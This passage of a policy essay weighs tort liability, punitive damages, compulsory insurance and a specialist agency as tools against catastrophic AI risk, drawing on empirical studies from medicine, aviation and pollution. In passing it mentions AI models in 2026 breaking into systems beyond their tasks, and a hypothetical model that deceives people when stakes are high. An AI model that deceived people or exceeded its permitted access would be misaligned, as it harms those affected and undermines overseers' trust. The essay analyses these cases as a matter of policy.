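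Both the clinical trial award and the $100 billion award are 200 times the compensatory damages. If the limit were nine times compensatory damages, a court could add at most $4.5 billion to a $500 million award. The developer would then expect to pay $45 million for a risk worth $1 billion.

The Court does allow judges to consider potential harm. In 1993 it upheld a $10 million award against a company that had caused only $19,000 of damage, partly because the company's scheme could have caused much more. This is probably Weil's best precedent. But in *State Farm* the Court referred to potential harm to the plaintiff and barred courts from punishing a defendant for other people's hypothetical claims. In 2007 it added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case, which would include nearly everyone harmed in the catastrophe Weil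 has in mind.

Weil replies that some precedents allow high ratios, and that a statute would warn companies in advance, which is part of what the Constitution requires. The warning would help with the complaint that such awards are arbitrary, but not with the objection about people outside the case.

In 2008, in a suit over the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Supreme Court also capped punitive damages in maritime cases at the amount of compensatory damages. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises the Court for deriving that cap from the median ratio in past verdicts, and Calandrillo (2012) argues on economic grounds that the Court's whole approach to punitive damages is misguided. Many states cap punitive damages too. Texas generally allows twice the plaintiff's economic losses plus up to $750,000, and Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Holds Exemplary Damages Cap Applies* (2026) reports that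 the calculation uses only the defendant's own share of those losses. If a jury found a developer 20% at fault for an accident that caused $500 million in economic losses, the cap would be about $200 million.

A legislature that likes Weil's idea could avoid some of these rules by creating a civil penalty for the risk, payable to the state. A separate constitutional ban on excessive fines would apply, but the penalty would not have to depend on one plaintiff's loss, and a plaintiff who lost $100,000 would not receive $20 million. Weil has suggested that plaintiffs need not receive all the punitive damages.

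### Estimating a risk nobody has seen

A jury would have to decide how likely the catastrophe was. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause one. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would try. Multiplying a 10% chance of capability by a 1% chance of trying gives the 0.1% in the example. The sum of the results would be a minimum, since evaluators would miss some dangers.

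Small errors in these estimates would change the award greatly. If one expert put the chance at 0.1% and another at 0.5%, the award could be $100 billion or $500 billion. Experts disagree at least this much about AI risk in general. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents said 25% or more.

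Weil has three replies. First, any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, even if officials never state one. Second, a jury would know more than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it would have seen how the system failed. Third, individual juries can be wrong, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

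The first reply is right, but the second conflicts with Weil's own method. He says jurors should estimate the risk from what the developer knew or should have known at release, and not raise the estimate because an accident followed. The experiments on hindsight suggest many jurors would raise it anyway.

The third reply fails when the largest awards exceed what a developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, the developer is worth exactly that, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer would pay only $60 billion on average, because it can pay at most $100 billion of the larger award. Uncertainty therefore weakens deterrence even when juries are unbiased.

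### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer could also respond by preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. For example, it might train a model never to deceive participants in a clinical trial, without making it less likely to deceive people when the stakes are higher.

Weil worries about this failure, and his formula partly guards against it. If the developer cut the chance of the $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5% but did nothing about the catastrophe, the award would double to $200 billion. The developer would still expect to pay $1 billion, so it would gain little unless it eliminated payable accidents altogether. The weighting for related accidents also makes awards largest where the same precautions would reduce both risks.

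The protection again depends on the developer's wealth. A developer worth $100 billion could not pay the doubled award, so halving the chance of the small accident would halve its expected payment to $500 million. Weil also accepts that his scheme would not deter a catastrophe that was unlikely to be preceded by a smaller accident. He sees no strong reason to expect this kind of catastrophe, but thinks it would call for other policies.

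The break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 support Weil on this point, since they show models causing minor harm in ways that suggest larger dangers. But Anthropic found its cases only by searching its own records, and a developer that might owe $100 billion for such a discovery would have a strong reason not to search. Weil's damages would need to come with a duty to keep records and report incidents, backed by penalties large enough that a developer would expect to lose more by staying silent than by reporting.

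### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would let a developer worth $3 billion pay for $10 billion of harm. If insurance were voluntary, the developer would probably buy too little, because 70% of the price of full cover would go toward losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

A legislature could require the developer to insure against the full $10 billion under strict liability. Suppose insurers charged exactly the claims they expected to pay and could see which safety process the developer used. They would charge $200 million for the weak process and $100 million for the sound one. The sound process would be cheaper overall, at $140 million including the cost of the process itself. The developer would then release the model only if it expected to earn more than $140 million, which is the right test when nobody else benefits. Without insurance, it would release the model if it expected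 to earn more than $60 million.

If insurers could not tell the processes apart, compulsory insurance could lead developers to take less care. Without insurance, a developer worth $5 billion would choose the sound process because its total cost would be $90 million, compared with $100 million for the weak one. With full cover at a fixed price, the sound process would add $40 million to the developer's costs and save it nothing, so the developer would switch to the weak one.

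Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared compulsory insurance with a rule that a company must own a minimum amount of assets before it may do something dangerous. He found that insurance is better when insurers can observe how much care the company takes. When they cannot, the asset rule may be better, since it leaves the company's own money at stake. In the running example, a $4 billion minimum would be enough to make strict liability work. But it would exclude a small developer whose model was worth releasing, as could high insurance premiums.

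Weil wants the required cover to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do, and the developer could release it only after finding an insurer or enough capital of its own to cover that harm. This would also restrain a developer whose leaders dismiss the danger, since they would have to persuade a more cautious insurer. Weil was still presenting the idea alongside his proposal for punitive damages in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

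Developers may not be able to buy enough insurance. Weil told Filan in 2024 that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and AI developers have struggled to buy far less than that. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure lower. Even $300 million is only 3% of the loss in the running example. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use new standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers worry that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas house fires and car crashes mostly happen independently.

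If no insurer will sell $10 billion of cover, requiring it effectively bans release by any developer that cannot put up the money itself. Weil accepts this because a model nobody will insure may be too dangerous to release. But insurers may also refuse because they have no past claims to base a price on, and then the rule would block safe models from small companies while the richest developers kept releasing theirs.

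### Price-Anderson and pooled cover

The American nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as since amended, requires the operator of a large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, paid in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, so the second layer has never been needed.

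Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects to its cap on liability, which leaves the public to bear the largest losses, but he does not object to pooling. He thinks a cap is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A pool could pay victims more than a single developer could, whether or not the law capped what the industry owed.

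Friedman's proposal keeps the pool without requiring a cap. If one frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the others would cover the rest. In the running example, four rivals would share the missing $7 billion. The $3 billion developer would still save $10 million by choosing the weak process, and it would still lose everything in a catastrophe. But its choice would cost its rivals $70 million in expected payments, so they would have good reason to press it to change, or even to pay for part of its safety work. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate on this.

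He would base each company's contribution on its riskiness, estimated from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures are easy to check, but they mainly measure size, so two equally large companies would owe the same even if one had a much better safety process. Price-Anderson has a similar weakness, because its second layer charges a well-run reactor as much as a badly run one. AI companies might also all lose value together after a catastrophe, leaving the pool short when victims needed it.

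### What the wealth of the largest developers changes

The largest developers are far richer than the one in the example. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and ended the year with about $95 billion in cash and securities it could easily sell. It could pay for a $10 billion catastrophe in full, so strict liability would lead it to choose the sound process. At that scale, the judgment-proof problem is no reason for a legislature to prefer negligence.

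A developer's wealth covers less of the damage from a larger disaster. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Large developers may also need to take more expensive precautions. Suppose delaying a model by several months would cost a developer $5 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The delay would reduce expected damage by $10 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would choose to delay only if it had more than $500 billion to lose. Under simple negligence, $250 billion would be enough.

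A company's market value can also overstate what victims could collect. By 2018, BP put the total cost of the Deepwater Horizon disaster at about $65 billion. It covered this by selling assets and spreading some payments over many years, which it could do because its oil was still in demand. But much of an AI developer's value comes from the profits investors expect, which could disappear if its model caused a catastrophe and governments shut it down.

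That loss would deter carelessness even without a lawsuit, but it would also make negligence liability a weaker deterrent. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy most of the $3 billion developer's value whether or not it had been careful. A careful developer would then avoid damages but still lose most of its business. If the catastrophe would destroy more than $2 billion of that value, the sound process would cost the developer more than $60 million, and it would choose the weak one.

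A rich company can protect itself further by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts usually treat a subsidiary as a separate company and make the parent pay only in unusual cases, such as fraud. Shavell's 1986 article lists parent-company liability as one possible remedy. A statute that made the parent liable for catastrophic harm would stop Alphabet, for example, from limiting its losses to the assets it left in an AI subsidiary.

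Even a developer that can pay any judgment will take too little care if courts undervalue the harm. Weil points out that in almost every state, damages for a death do not include the value of the person's life to that person. Relatives can recover what they have lost, such as income and care, and the estate can recover for suffering before death. Regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide which precautions are worthwhile, so 1,000 deaths would count as $10 billion of harm. If courts awarded $3 million for each death, the developer would owe $3 billion. Under strict liability, it would choose the weak process, just as it would if it had only $3 billion. Weil would amend state wrongful-death laws to include the value of the lost life itself.

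## Checking whether liability makes firms safer

The running example works only if developers choose their precautions by comparing each one's cost with the damages they expect to pay. No AI catastrophe has yet shown whether they do. The best evidence comes from medicine, aviation and pollution, where legislatures or courts changed the liability rules and researchers could compare outcomes before and after.

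### Raising the standard for doctors

American courts usually judge a doctor by what other doctors do. Under the "locality rule", a doctor only had to match nearby doctors. From the 1960s, most states replaced this rule with a national standard, which raised the level of care required in states where care was worse than average and lowered it in states where care was better.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) used this change and hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to test whether the content of a legal standard matters. About 14 states adopted the national standard in that period, most in the 1980s, according to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality*. For comparison, they also studied caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a careless doctor's victims can collect but don't change the standard of care.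 The table shows the average change in five rates after each reform. A fall means better care.

| Rate | Damage cap | Higher standard | Lower standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% | +5.2% |
| Hospital admissions that good earlier care would have avoided | +0.3% | −47.4% | −1.4% |
| The same, counting only cases where doctors have little choice about admission | −0.5% | −54.5% | −1.1% |
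| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | −40.3% | +11% |

None of the changes after damage caps was statistically significant. Care improved where the legal standard rose, but mostly did not get worse in states where it fell. Deaths in those states rose by 5%, but largely before the new rule took effect. The increase in delivery complications is the main sign that any doctors became less careful.

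Chance might explain some of the gains, because states with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. But the gap did not start closing until the rules changed, and the best states did not fall towards the average, as they should have if chance were the cause. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Frakes and Jena added controls for patients, hospitals and trends in each state, the estimated fall in avoidable admissions shrank from 47% to 22%, while the estimated fall in injuries to mothers grew from 13% to 29%. In the version they published in 2016, they concluded only that quality "may improve" when the standard rises.

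One explanation for the weak effect of damage caps is that if the law asks doctors only to do what doctors usually do, larger damages give them little reason to do better. Damages can improve usual practice only if doctors worry that a court will think usual care is better than it is.

This supports telling courts to compare a developer with its most careful rival, not with the average one. But the national standard for doctors was still based on usual practice, only across a larger area. It brought weaker states closer to the average, but gives little evidence about whether a court could push a whole profession beyond what its best members already do. For AI, it is better evidence that a legal standard could improve the developers with the worst safety protocols than that it could improve the leaders.

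Frakes and Jena suggest that doctors may have changed because the new rule taught them that better care was possible and worthwhile, rather than because they feared lawsuits. If so, good public guidance might achieve part of the same improvement without the threat of damages.

### Limiting what patients can collect

Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable hospital injuries became more common after states adopted such caps. In a 2015 review of an early version for Jotwell, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reported an increase of 10% to 15% compared with 26 states that did not adopt caps in those years. The death rate did not noticeably rise.

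The researchers relied on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. They also acknowledged that another change in the five states' health systems could have caused the increase. That is hard to rule out with only five states, although the results were similar across states and types of injury.

This conflicts with what Frakes and Jena found for damage caps. In the simplest version of their analysis, an increase of more than about 7% was unlikely for any of the five rates. Timing may explain part of the conflict. Zabinski and Black found that care deteriorated gradually, and a study covering mainly the first years after a cap could miss this. The two studies also counted different kinds of error, and most of the caps Frakes and Jena studied dated from the 1980s.

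Most other research has found little effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of doctors' exposure to lawsuits. Outside obstetrics, 15 of the 20 studies of patient deaths found no link with liability, and the other five found limited evidence of one. Five of 12 studies of other measures, such as patient injuries and satisfaction, found a link in at least some analyses. An editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review combined subtle legal reforms with very different measures of liability, such as insurance premiums, which may have hidden real effects. The editorial also pointed out that doctors often misunderstand the law and respond little to actual differences in their legal risk.

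*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a more recent review, covers more than 100 findings and concludes that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally do not harm patients. It lists Zabinski and Black's result among the exceptions. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but its conclusion matches that of the 2020 review. The 2026 review also describes an extreme case, in which active-duty soldiers cannot sue the doctors who treat them on military bases. Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found no evidence that this immunity affected outcomes for mothers and babies.

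These results are only weak evidence against using damages to make AI developers careful, because malpractice law is an unusually poor test of deterrence. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. When a claim succeeds, an insurer normally pays, and the doctor's premium usually stays the same. Doctors also have professional and moral reasons to avoid hurting patients, regardless of the law.

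A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would probably face claims from most of the victims, and it could insure only a small part of the loss. Damages should therefore influence it more than they influence a doctor. But this difference would shrink if victims often failed to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the harm.

### Ending liability for older aircraft

In 1994 Congress ended most product liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Manufacturers had faced lawsuits over planes built decades earlier, and several had stopped production or gone bankrupt. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) studied a sample of 20,000 planes between 1982 and 2003 and found that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced a plane's chance of having an accident in a given year by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. Their final paper put the reduction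 at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

Less liability made flying safer here because owners and pilots took more care once they had less hope of compensation for an accident. They retired older planes sooner, made far fewer flights at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The manufacturers had designed and built these planes long before, so they could do little more to make them safe.

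Several checks support this account. The researchers found a similar drop among planes that turned 18 after the law had passed, and no drop when they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987. The weakest check, a direct comparison of planes aged 17 and 19, suggested a 15% fall in accidents, but the result was not statistically significant.

For AI, the study is most relevant to businesses that use models. If a company could always recover its losses from the developer, it might supervise its AI agents less carefully. That is a reason to let a developer owe less to a careless customer, but not to let it owe less to strangers, who can rarely protect themselves. Congress made a similar distinction in 1994. AVweb's *GARA* explains that people outside the aircraft, such as those hurt on the ground, can still sue the manufacturer.

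Developers also differ from the makers of old planes because they can keep improving a model that runs on their own servers. If a law ended liability for older models, developers would have less reason to monitor and fix them. A developer that has published a model's weights is more like the aircraft manufacturer, since it cannot recall the copies.

The law also seems to have affected how many planes companies built. Lawsuits fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, and Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, began making them again. This fits both Shavell's prediction that liability reduces the level of a risky activity and the objection that liability can drive useful products off the market. However, Helland and Tabarrok did not try to separate the law's effect on production from other causes.

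### Strict liability for toxic spills

Research on pollution offers the most direct comparison of strict liability with negligence. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up the worst toxic sites, however careful they were. States have their own laws for less serious sites. Twenty-seven states applied strict liability to these sites in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The others relied on negligence.

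Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared states using nine years of spills reported to the federal government. In an earlier study, they had found that states with strict liability had more spills, even after adopting it. But states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Once they accounted for this, strict liability appeared to make spills less severe. The published article, Alberini and Austin (2002), found that it reduced both the frequency and severity of releases.

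The conclusion therefore depends on a statistical model of why states chose their laws. Austin and Alberini (2001) stated that the benefit appears only when the analysis includes that choice. If the model left out an important reason, the estimate could be wrong. Strict liability might also make companies less willing to report spills, which would look like an improvement in safety. Federal law already covered the worst sites, so the study measured only what state laws added, not the full effect of strict liability.

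The same problem could mislead anyone who compares AI laws. California, for example, is home to many of the leading developers, so it has more reason than most states to regulate them. If it adopted strict liability and later had more AI incidents than other states, that would not show that the rule had failed.

Alberini and Austin also found signs that companies avoided liability by leaving risky work to smaller firms. In a well-known case from 1973, Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. The plant released Kepone into the James River in Virginia and contaminated its own indoor air. Federal officials fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid.

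The 1999 paper suggested that this practice was widespread, but the 2002 article was more cautious. Smaller firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability, which suggests that they had specialised in riskier work, but their number had not clearly grown. They may also have taken less care simply because they had little to lose. Earlier research on diseases caused by dangerous workplaces provides stronger evidence that firms deliberately avoided liability. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape this kind of liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

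Even so, strict liability seems to have reduced spills overall. A legislature that wants the same result for AI should expect some developers to move dangerous work into companies that cannot pay damages. A large developer could, for example, license its model to a start-up that sells hacking agents. If the start-up were independent, a rule that makes parent companies liable would not reach the developer, so the law would also have to cover the developer that supplied the model or require the start-up to carry insurance.

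The aviation and pollution studies reach opposite conclusions about liability, but both can be right because the situations differed. The 1994 law removed liability from manufacturers that could no longer make their old planes safer, and pilots took more care. The state pollution laws imposed liability on companies that still controlled the danger, while people living near a chemical plant could do little to prevent a spill. A catastrophe caused by a model that the developer still operates would usually be more like the spill, since the developer could do more than the victims to prevent it.

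### Safe harbours, compliance programmes and AI companies

There is much less evidence on laws that reward companies for having a good safety programme. Nobody appears to have measured whether Ohio's or Utah's cybersecurity safe harbour made companies harder to hack. Such a study would be difficult because companies that adopt a recognised security framework may also look for breaches more carefully and so report more of them.

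Research on disclosure laws comes closest to testing whether liability makes firms safer. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found in 2011 that state laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. Disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits, but it also lets customers protect themselves, so the study does not show how much of the reduction came from liability.

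The evidence on compliance programmes is less encouraging. In 2002 Marie McKendall and colleagues used large companies' records of workplace safety violations to test the assumption behind the credit in the US Sentencing Guidelines, and found no sign that companies with more extensive ethics programmes broke the law less often. Companies with a history of violations may have adopted such programmes in response, so the result does not prove that the programmes were useless. But it is a reason to give developers credit for a safety protocol only if they show that it changed what their staff did.

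The evidence on AI developers so far consists of individual cases. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's family sued. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while defending the Garcia suit and others. Both changes suggest that lawsuits can influence developers quickly, but the companies were also facing a federal inquiry, critical press coverage and new bills in several states. No study appears to have separated the effect of the lawsuits from that of these other pressures.

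These changes also came after families had suffered harm and identified a specific problem. They provide little evidence about whether the prospect of a lawsuit makes a developer look for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

### Applying the findings to catastrophes

Researchers could study hospitals, planes and chemical plants because they have accidents every year. Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough data. In the running example, the sound process cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. To detect this difference reliably from outcomes alone, a researcher would need to observe about 2,300 releases under each process, during which roughly 70 catastrophes would happen.

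When medical events are rare, researchers can sometimes combine patients and outcomes to get a large enough sample, as UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *CA Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (2022) recommends. Researchers studying AI would have to combine catastrophes with smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, or study precautions directly, for example by checking whether a new law led developers to test for longer, delay more releases or protect their model weights better.

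Either approach could give the wrong answer about catastrophes. In Zabinski and Black's study, the same law affected injuries and deaths differently, and a liability rule might also affect a developer's small incidents differently from its largest risks.

It will also be hard to find a comparison group. The medical and pollution studies compared states that changed their laws with states that did not. There are only a few frontier developers, and each sells the same models across the country. If one large state changed its liability rule, a developer would probably change its safety process everywhere or nowhere. Researchers would have to compare each developer with its own past conduct, while its models and the available safeguards were also changing quickly. They would need records from before the law took effect, so a legislature that wants to know whether its rule works should first require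 developers to keep them.

Another difference is that hospitals can learn from the claims against them. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* describes interviews in which hospital risk managers said they used malpractice claims to find problems in patient care. The managers may have overstated how useful the claims were, but a hospital sees many of them and can look for patterns. A developer cannot learn about catastrophes this way, though it could learn from suits over smaller harms and from its own incident records, unless a lawyer's advice to avoid creating evidence stops it from investigating.

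Medicine also had settled practices. When a state adopted the national standard, its doctors could learn what doctors elsewhere were doing and copy it. Frontier developers agree on much less, and the most important precautions may not exist yet. The medical evidence therefore applies better to known measures, such as isolating a hacking test from the internet, than to dangers that nobody knows how to control.

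The tendency to leave dangerous work to firms with few assets is more likely to carry over to AI. It requires only that a company can separate its profits from its liabilities, not that accidents are frequent or practice is settled. A larger potential loss makes that separation more valuable, so the incentive should be stronger for an AI catastrophe than for a chemical spill.

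## Choosing between courts and a specialist agency

A developer can avoid paying damages by leaving dangerous work to a company with few assets, but an inspector is harder to avoid. A legislature could therefore create a specialist agency, a public body with technical staff, to set safety standards for developers and enforce them before a catastrophe happens. The legislature would also have to decide what to leave to the courts.

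### Shavell's four criteria

Economists usually start from Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares damages with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Damages work best when companies understand the danger better than officials do, can pay for the harm, and expect their victims to sue. Rules work better when companies could not pay or would probably never be sued.

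An agency needs to know how dangerous each model is, because the right safety process depends on it. In the running example, the sound process costs $40 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Suppose a second developer's model is a tenth as dangerous and a third developer's is five times as dangerous. An agency that could not tell the models apart might require the sound process for all three. The second developer would then spend $40 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm. The third would stop at the sound process, even though spending another $60 million on the thorough one would prevent a further $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, each developer could use what it knew about its own model to choose the right process, provided it could pay for the harm it caused.

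Developers know their own models best, but the events of 2026 make their advantage look smaller. Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins until it searched its records, and it later changed its explanation of them. An agency can also learn things that no single developer knows, by comparing incidents at several companies and using secret intelligence about which groups are trying to build a weapon.

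Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer rules enforced by an agency, especially for the largest risks. The threat of damages has little effect on a developer that couldn't pay them, but an inspector can fine a company or stop a release while the company still has money and a business to lose.

Another reason to favour rules is that developers may escape lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI played a part. Victims of a catastrophe would know they had been harmed, but they might be unable to trace the harm to one model. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

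Some dangerous conduct would never lead to a successful suit. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from the model and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. Weil concludes that publishing model weights may need direct regulation.

Shavell thought that liability usually costs less to run than an agency, because courts act only after an accident, while an agency must inspect careful companies too. This is less clear for catastrophes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that only about half of the money from tort litigation reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. If legal and administrative costs took half of a $10 billion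 award, each release with a 1% chance of catastrophe would add $50 million in expected costs. An agency that spent $200 million a year and reviewed ten releases would cost $20 million per release. However, legal and administrative costs might take a smaller share of the award in one very large case, and developers would also have to pay to comply with the agency's rules.

Shavell thought a legislature could use both damages and rules. His criteria suggest relying mainly on damages for ordinary accidents and giving rules a larger part where harm could exceed a company's assets or be hard to trace. Both could be true of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

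### Juries, judges and agencies

The choice also depends on how well each institution could judge a safety process.

| | Jury | Judge with court-appointed experts | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Learns from each side's witnesses | Can get neutral advice | Can employ technical staff permanently |
| Timing | After harm, often years later | After harm, often years later | Can act before release |
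| Consistency | May differ from one trial to the next | Gives reasons that later judges can follow | Can apply one rule to every developer |
| Access to secrets | Sees what the parties obtain and the judge admits | Can let experts examine protected files | Can inspect regularly, if the law allows it |
| Outside pressure | Hard to lobby, but may sympathise with victims | Weak for federal judges, who serve for life; stronger for elected state judges | From politicians, developers and other industries |

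An agency's greatest advantage is that it can examine a safety process while it can still be fixed and before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight bias cannot affect its decision. Court rulings come slowly, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most tort claims settle, which leaves other developers without a ruling to follow.

Federal judges can appoint neutral experts, but a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993 found that only about a fifth of trial judges had ever done so. Their advice can also come late. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine claims that silicone breast implants caused immune system diseases. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support the claims. By then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had been in bankruptcy for more than three years.

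Constitutional rights to a jury would limit a legislature's power to replace juries with expert judges. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution gives both sides a right to a jury in most federal suits for damages, and most state constitutions contain a similar right. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the Seventh Amendment to an agency, holding that the federal securities regulator could not use in-house judges to fine a defendant for fraud. A developer could make the same argument against an agency that fined it for carelessness, since negligence is a traditional jury claim. The agency would be less open to this challenge when it wrote rules, inspected companies or decided whether to license a release.

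Different juries could also reach different verdicts about the same safety process. Suppose victims of a catastrophe brought ten separate cases, and each jury had an independent 25% chance of finding fault with a sound process. The chance that at least one jury would find fault would be about 94%. Ball argues that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by many months while they compete with China. Congress could correct an agency's mistakes in one place, but those mistakes would affect every developer at once.

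Some of the most important evidence may be secret. In a civil suit, the government can refuse to release military secrets, so victims might be unable to use classified tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. An agency whose staff had security clearance could see those tests, but developers might still hesitate to tell the agency everything. Ball argues that companies need an intermediary they trust not to use their information against them, and that a neutral private body would fill this role better than an aggressive regulator.

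Opponents of agencies often warn of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Ball adds that AI threatens the incomes of doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others, who would lobby a central regulator to restrict systems that compete with them. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder to capture because a company would have to influence many of them in different states. But industries can also lobby legislatures to weaken tort law, as the caps on malpractice damages show.

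Underfunding may be as serious a problem as capture. Ball's example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported its mission, but Congress still left it short of money and dependent on old computer systems. An underfunded AI agency would have to rely heavily on developers' own tests. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, then approved a plane whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

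### Whether tort law should come first

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a way to fill gaps in regulation, and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Until Congress creates a regulator, lawsuits can discourage some careless releases. Once an agency exists, lawsuits can add damages to its fines and cover dangers that its rules have missed.

Weil prefers courts to an agency. His argument starts with the risks that developers impose on people who get nothing in return. Governments can handle some problems of this kind with a tax, such as a tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials cannot measure the danger of an AI model the way they measure emissions, but a court can often trace the harm afterwards and make the developer pay. An agency would have to estimate both the risk and the cost of each precaution before it had seen the model fail, so some of its rules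 would be too strict and others too weak.

Weil also argues that rules, unlike strict liability, are poor at making companies look for new precautions, though they are good at making them adopt known ones. He compares this with nuclear power, where he thinks strict regulation after 1974 almost completely stifled construction even though nuclear plants were much safer than coal or gas plants.

These arguments show why an agency should not try to specify everything. But a jury gets its better information from an accident that has already happened. Waiting for an accident may be acceptable when the harm is a model breaking into one company's network, but clearly not when it is thousands of deaths. Weil proposes adding very large punitive damages after smaller accidents, which works only if those accidents happen before a catastrophe and the developer can pay.

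He also gives officials a larger role than the title *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* suggests. He wants legislatures to write the liability rules early instead of waiting for judges to do it. His insurance requirement, which he describes as partly a form of advance regulation, would require someone to measure each model's dangerous abilities. He also accepts that developers may be unable to stop hackers working for a foreign government, so some security rules and direct government help may be necessary.

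The remaining disagreement is about whether officials should choose precautions or only ensure that developers can pay for harm. Weil's version would interfere less with developers' judgment, but it needs insurers willing to cover enormous losses or developers rich enough to pay without insurance. Neither exists for the largest catastrophes. For those risks, the order proposed by van der Merwe and colleagues is better.

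### Whether the field is still too young for rules

In July 2024, Anthropic objected to an agency mainly because the field was young, and it warned that detailed requirements risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. The company accepted that this objection would weaken as the industry matured.

Rules for AI can become outdated. Ball notes that several early laws and proposals covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then introduced "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training and would have fallen below some of these thresholds. He would regulate the company instead of the individual model, partly because developers now update their models almost every week.

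By 2026 the field was more settled in some respects, because three states had passed laws with a common structure and the leading developers had years of experience with safety protocols. But most safety frameworks had low ratings, and Anthropic's first account of its break-ins was mistaken, which suggests that other parts of the field were still unsettled.

Anthropic's argument therefore still applies to precautions that researchers are trying to invent. It no longer applies to checking that a hacking test has no internet connection, logging what models do, securing model weights or reporting break-ins, because developers already know how to do these things. An agency that required them would not freeze any promising research.

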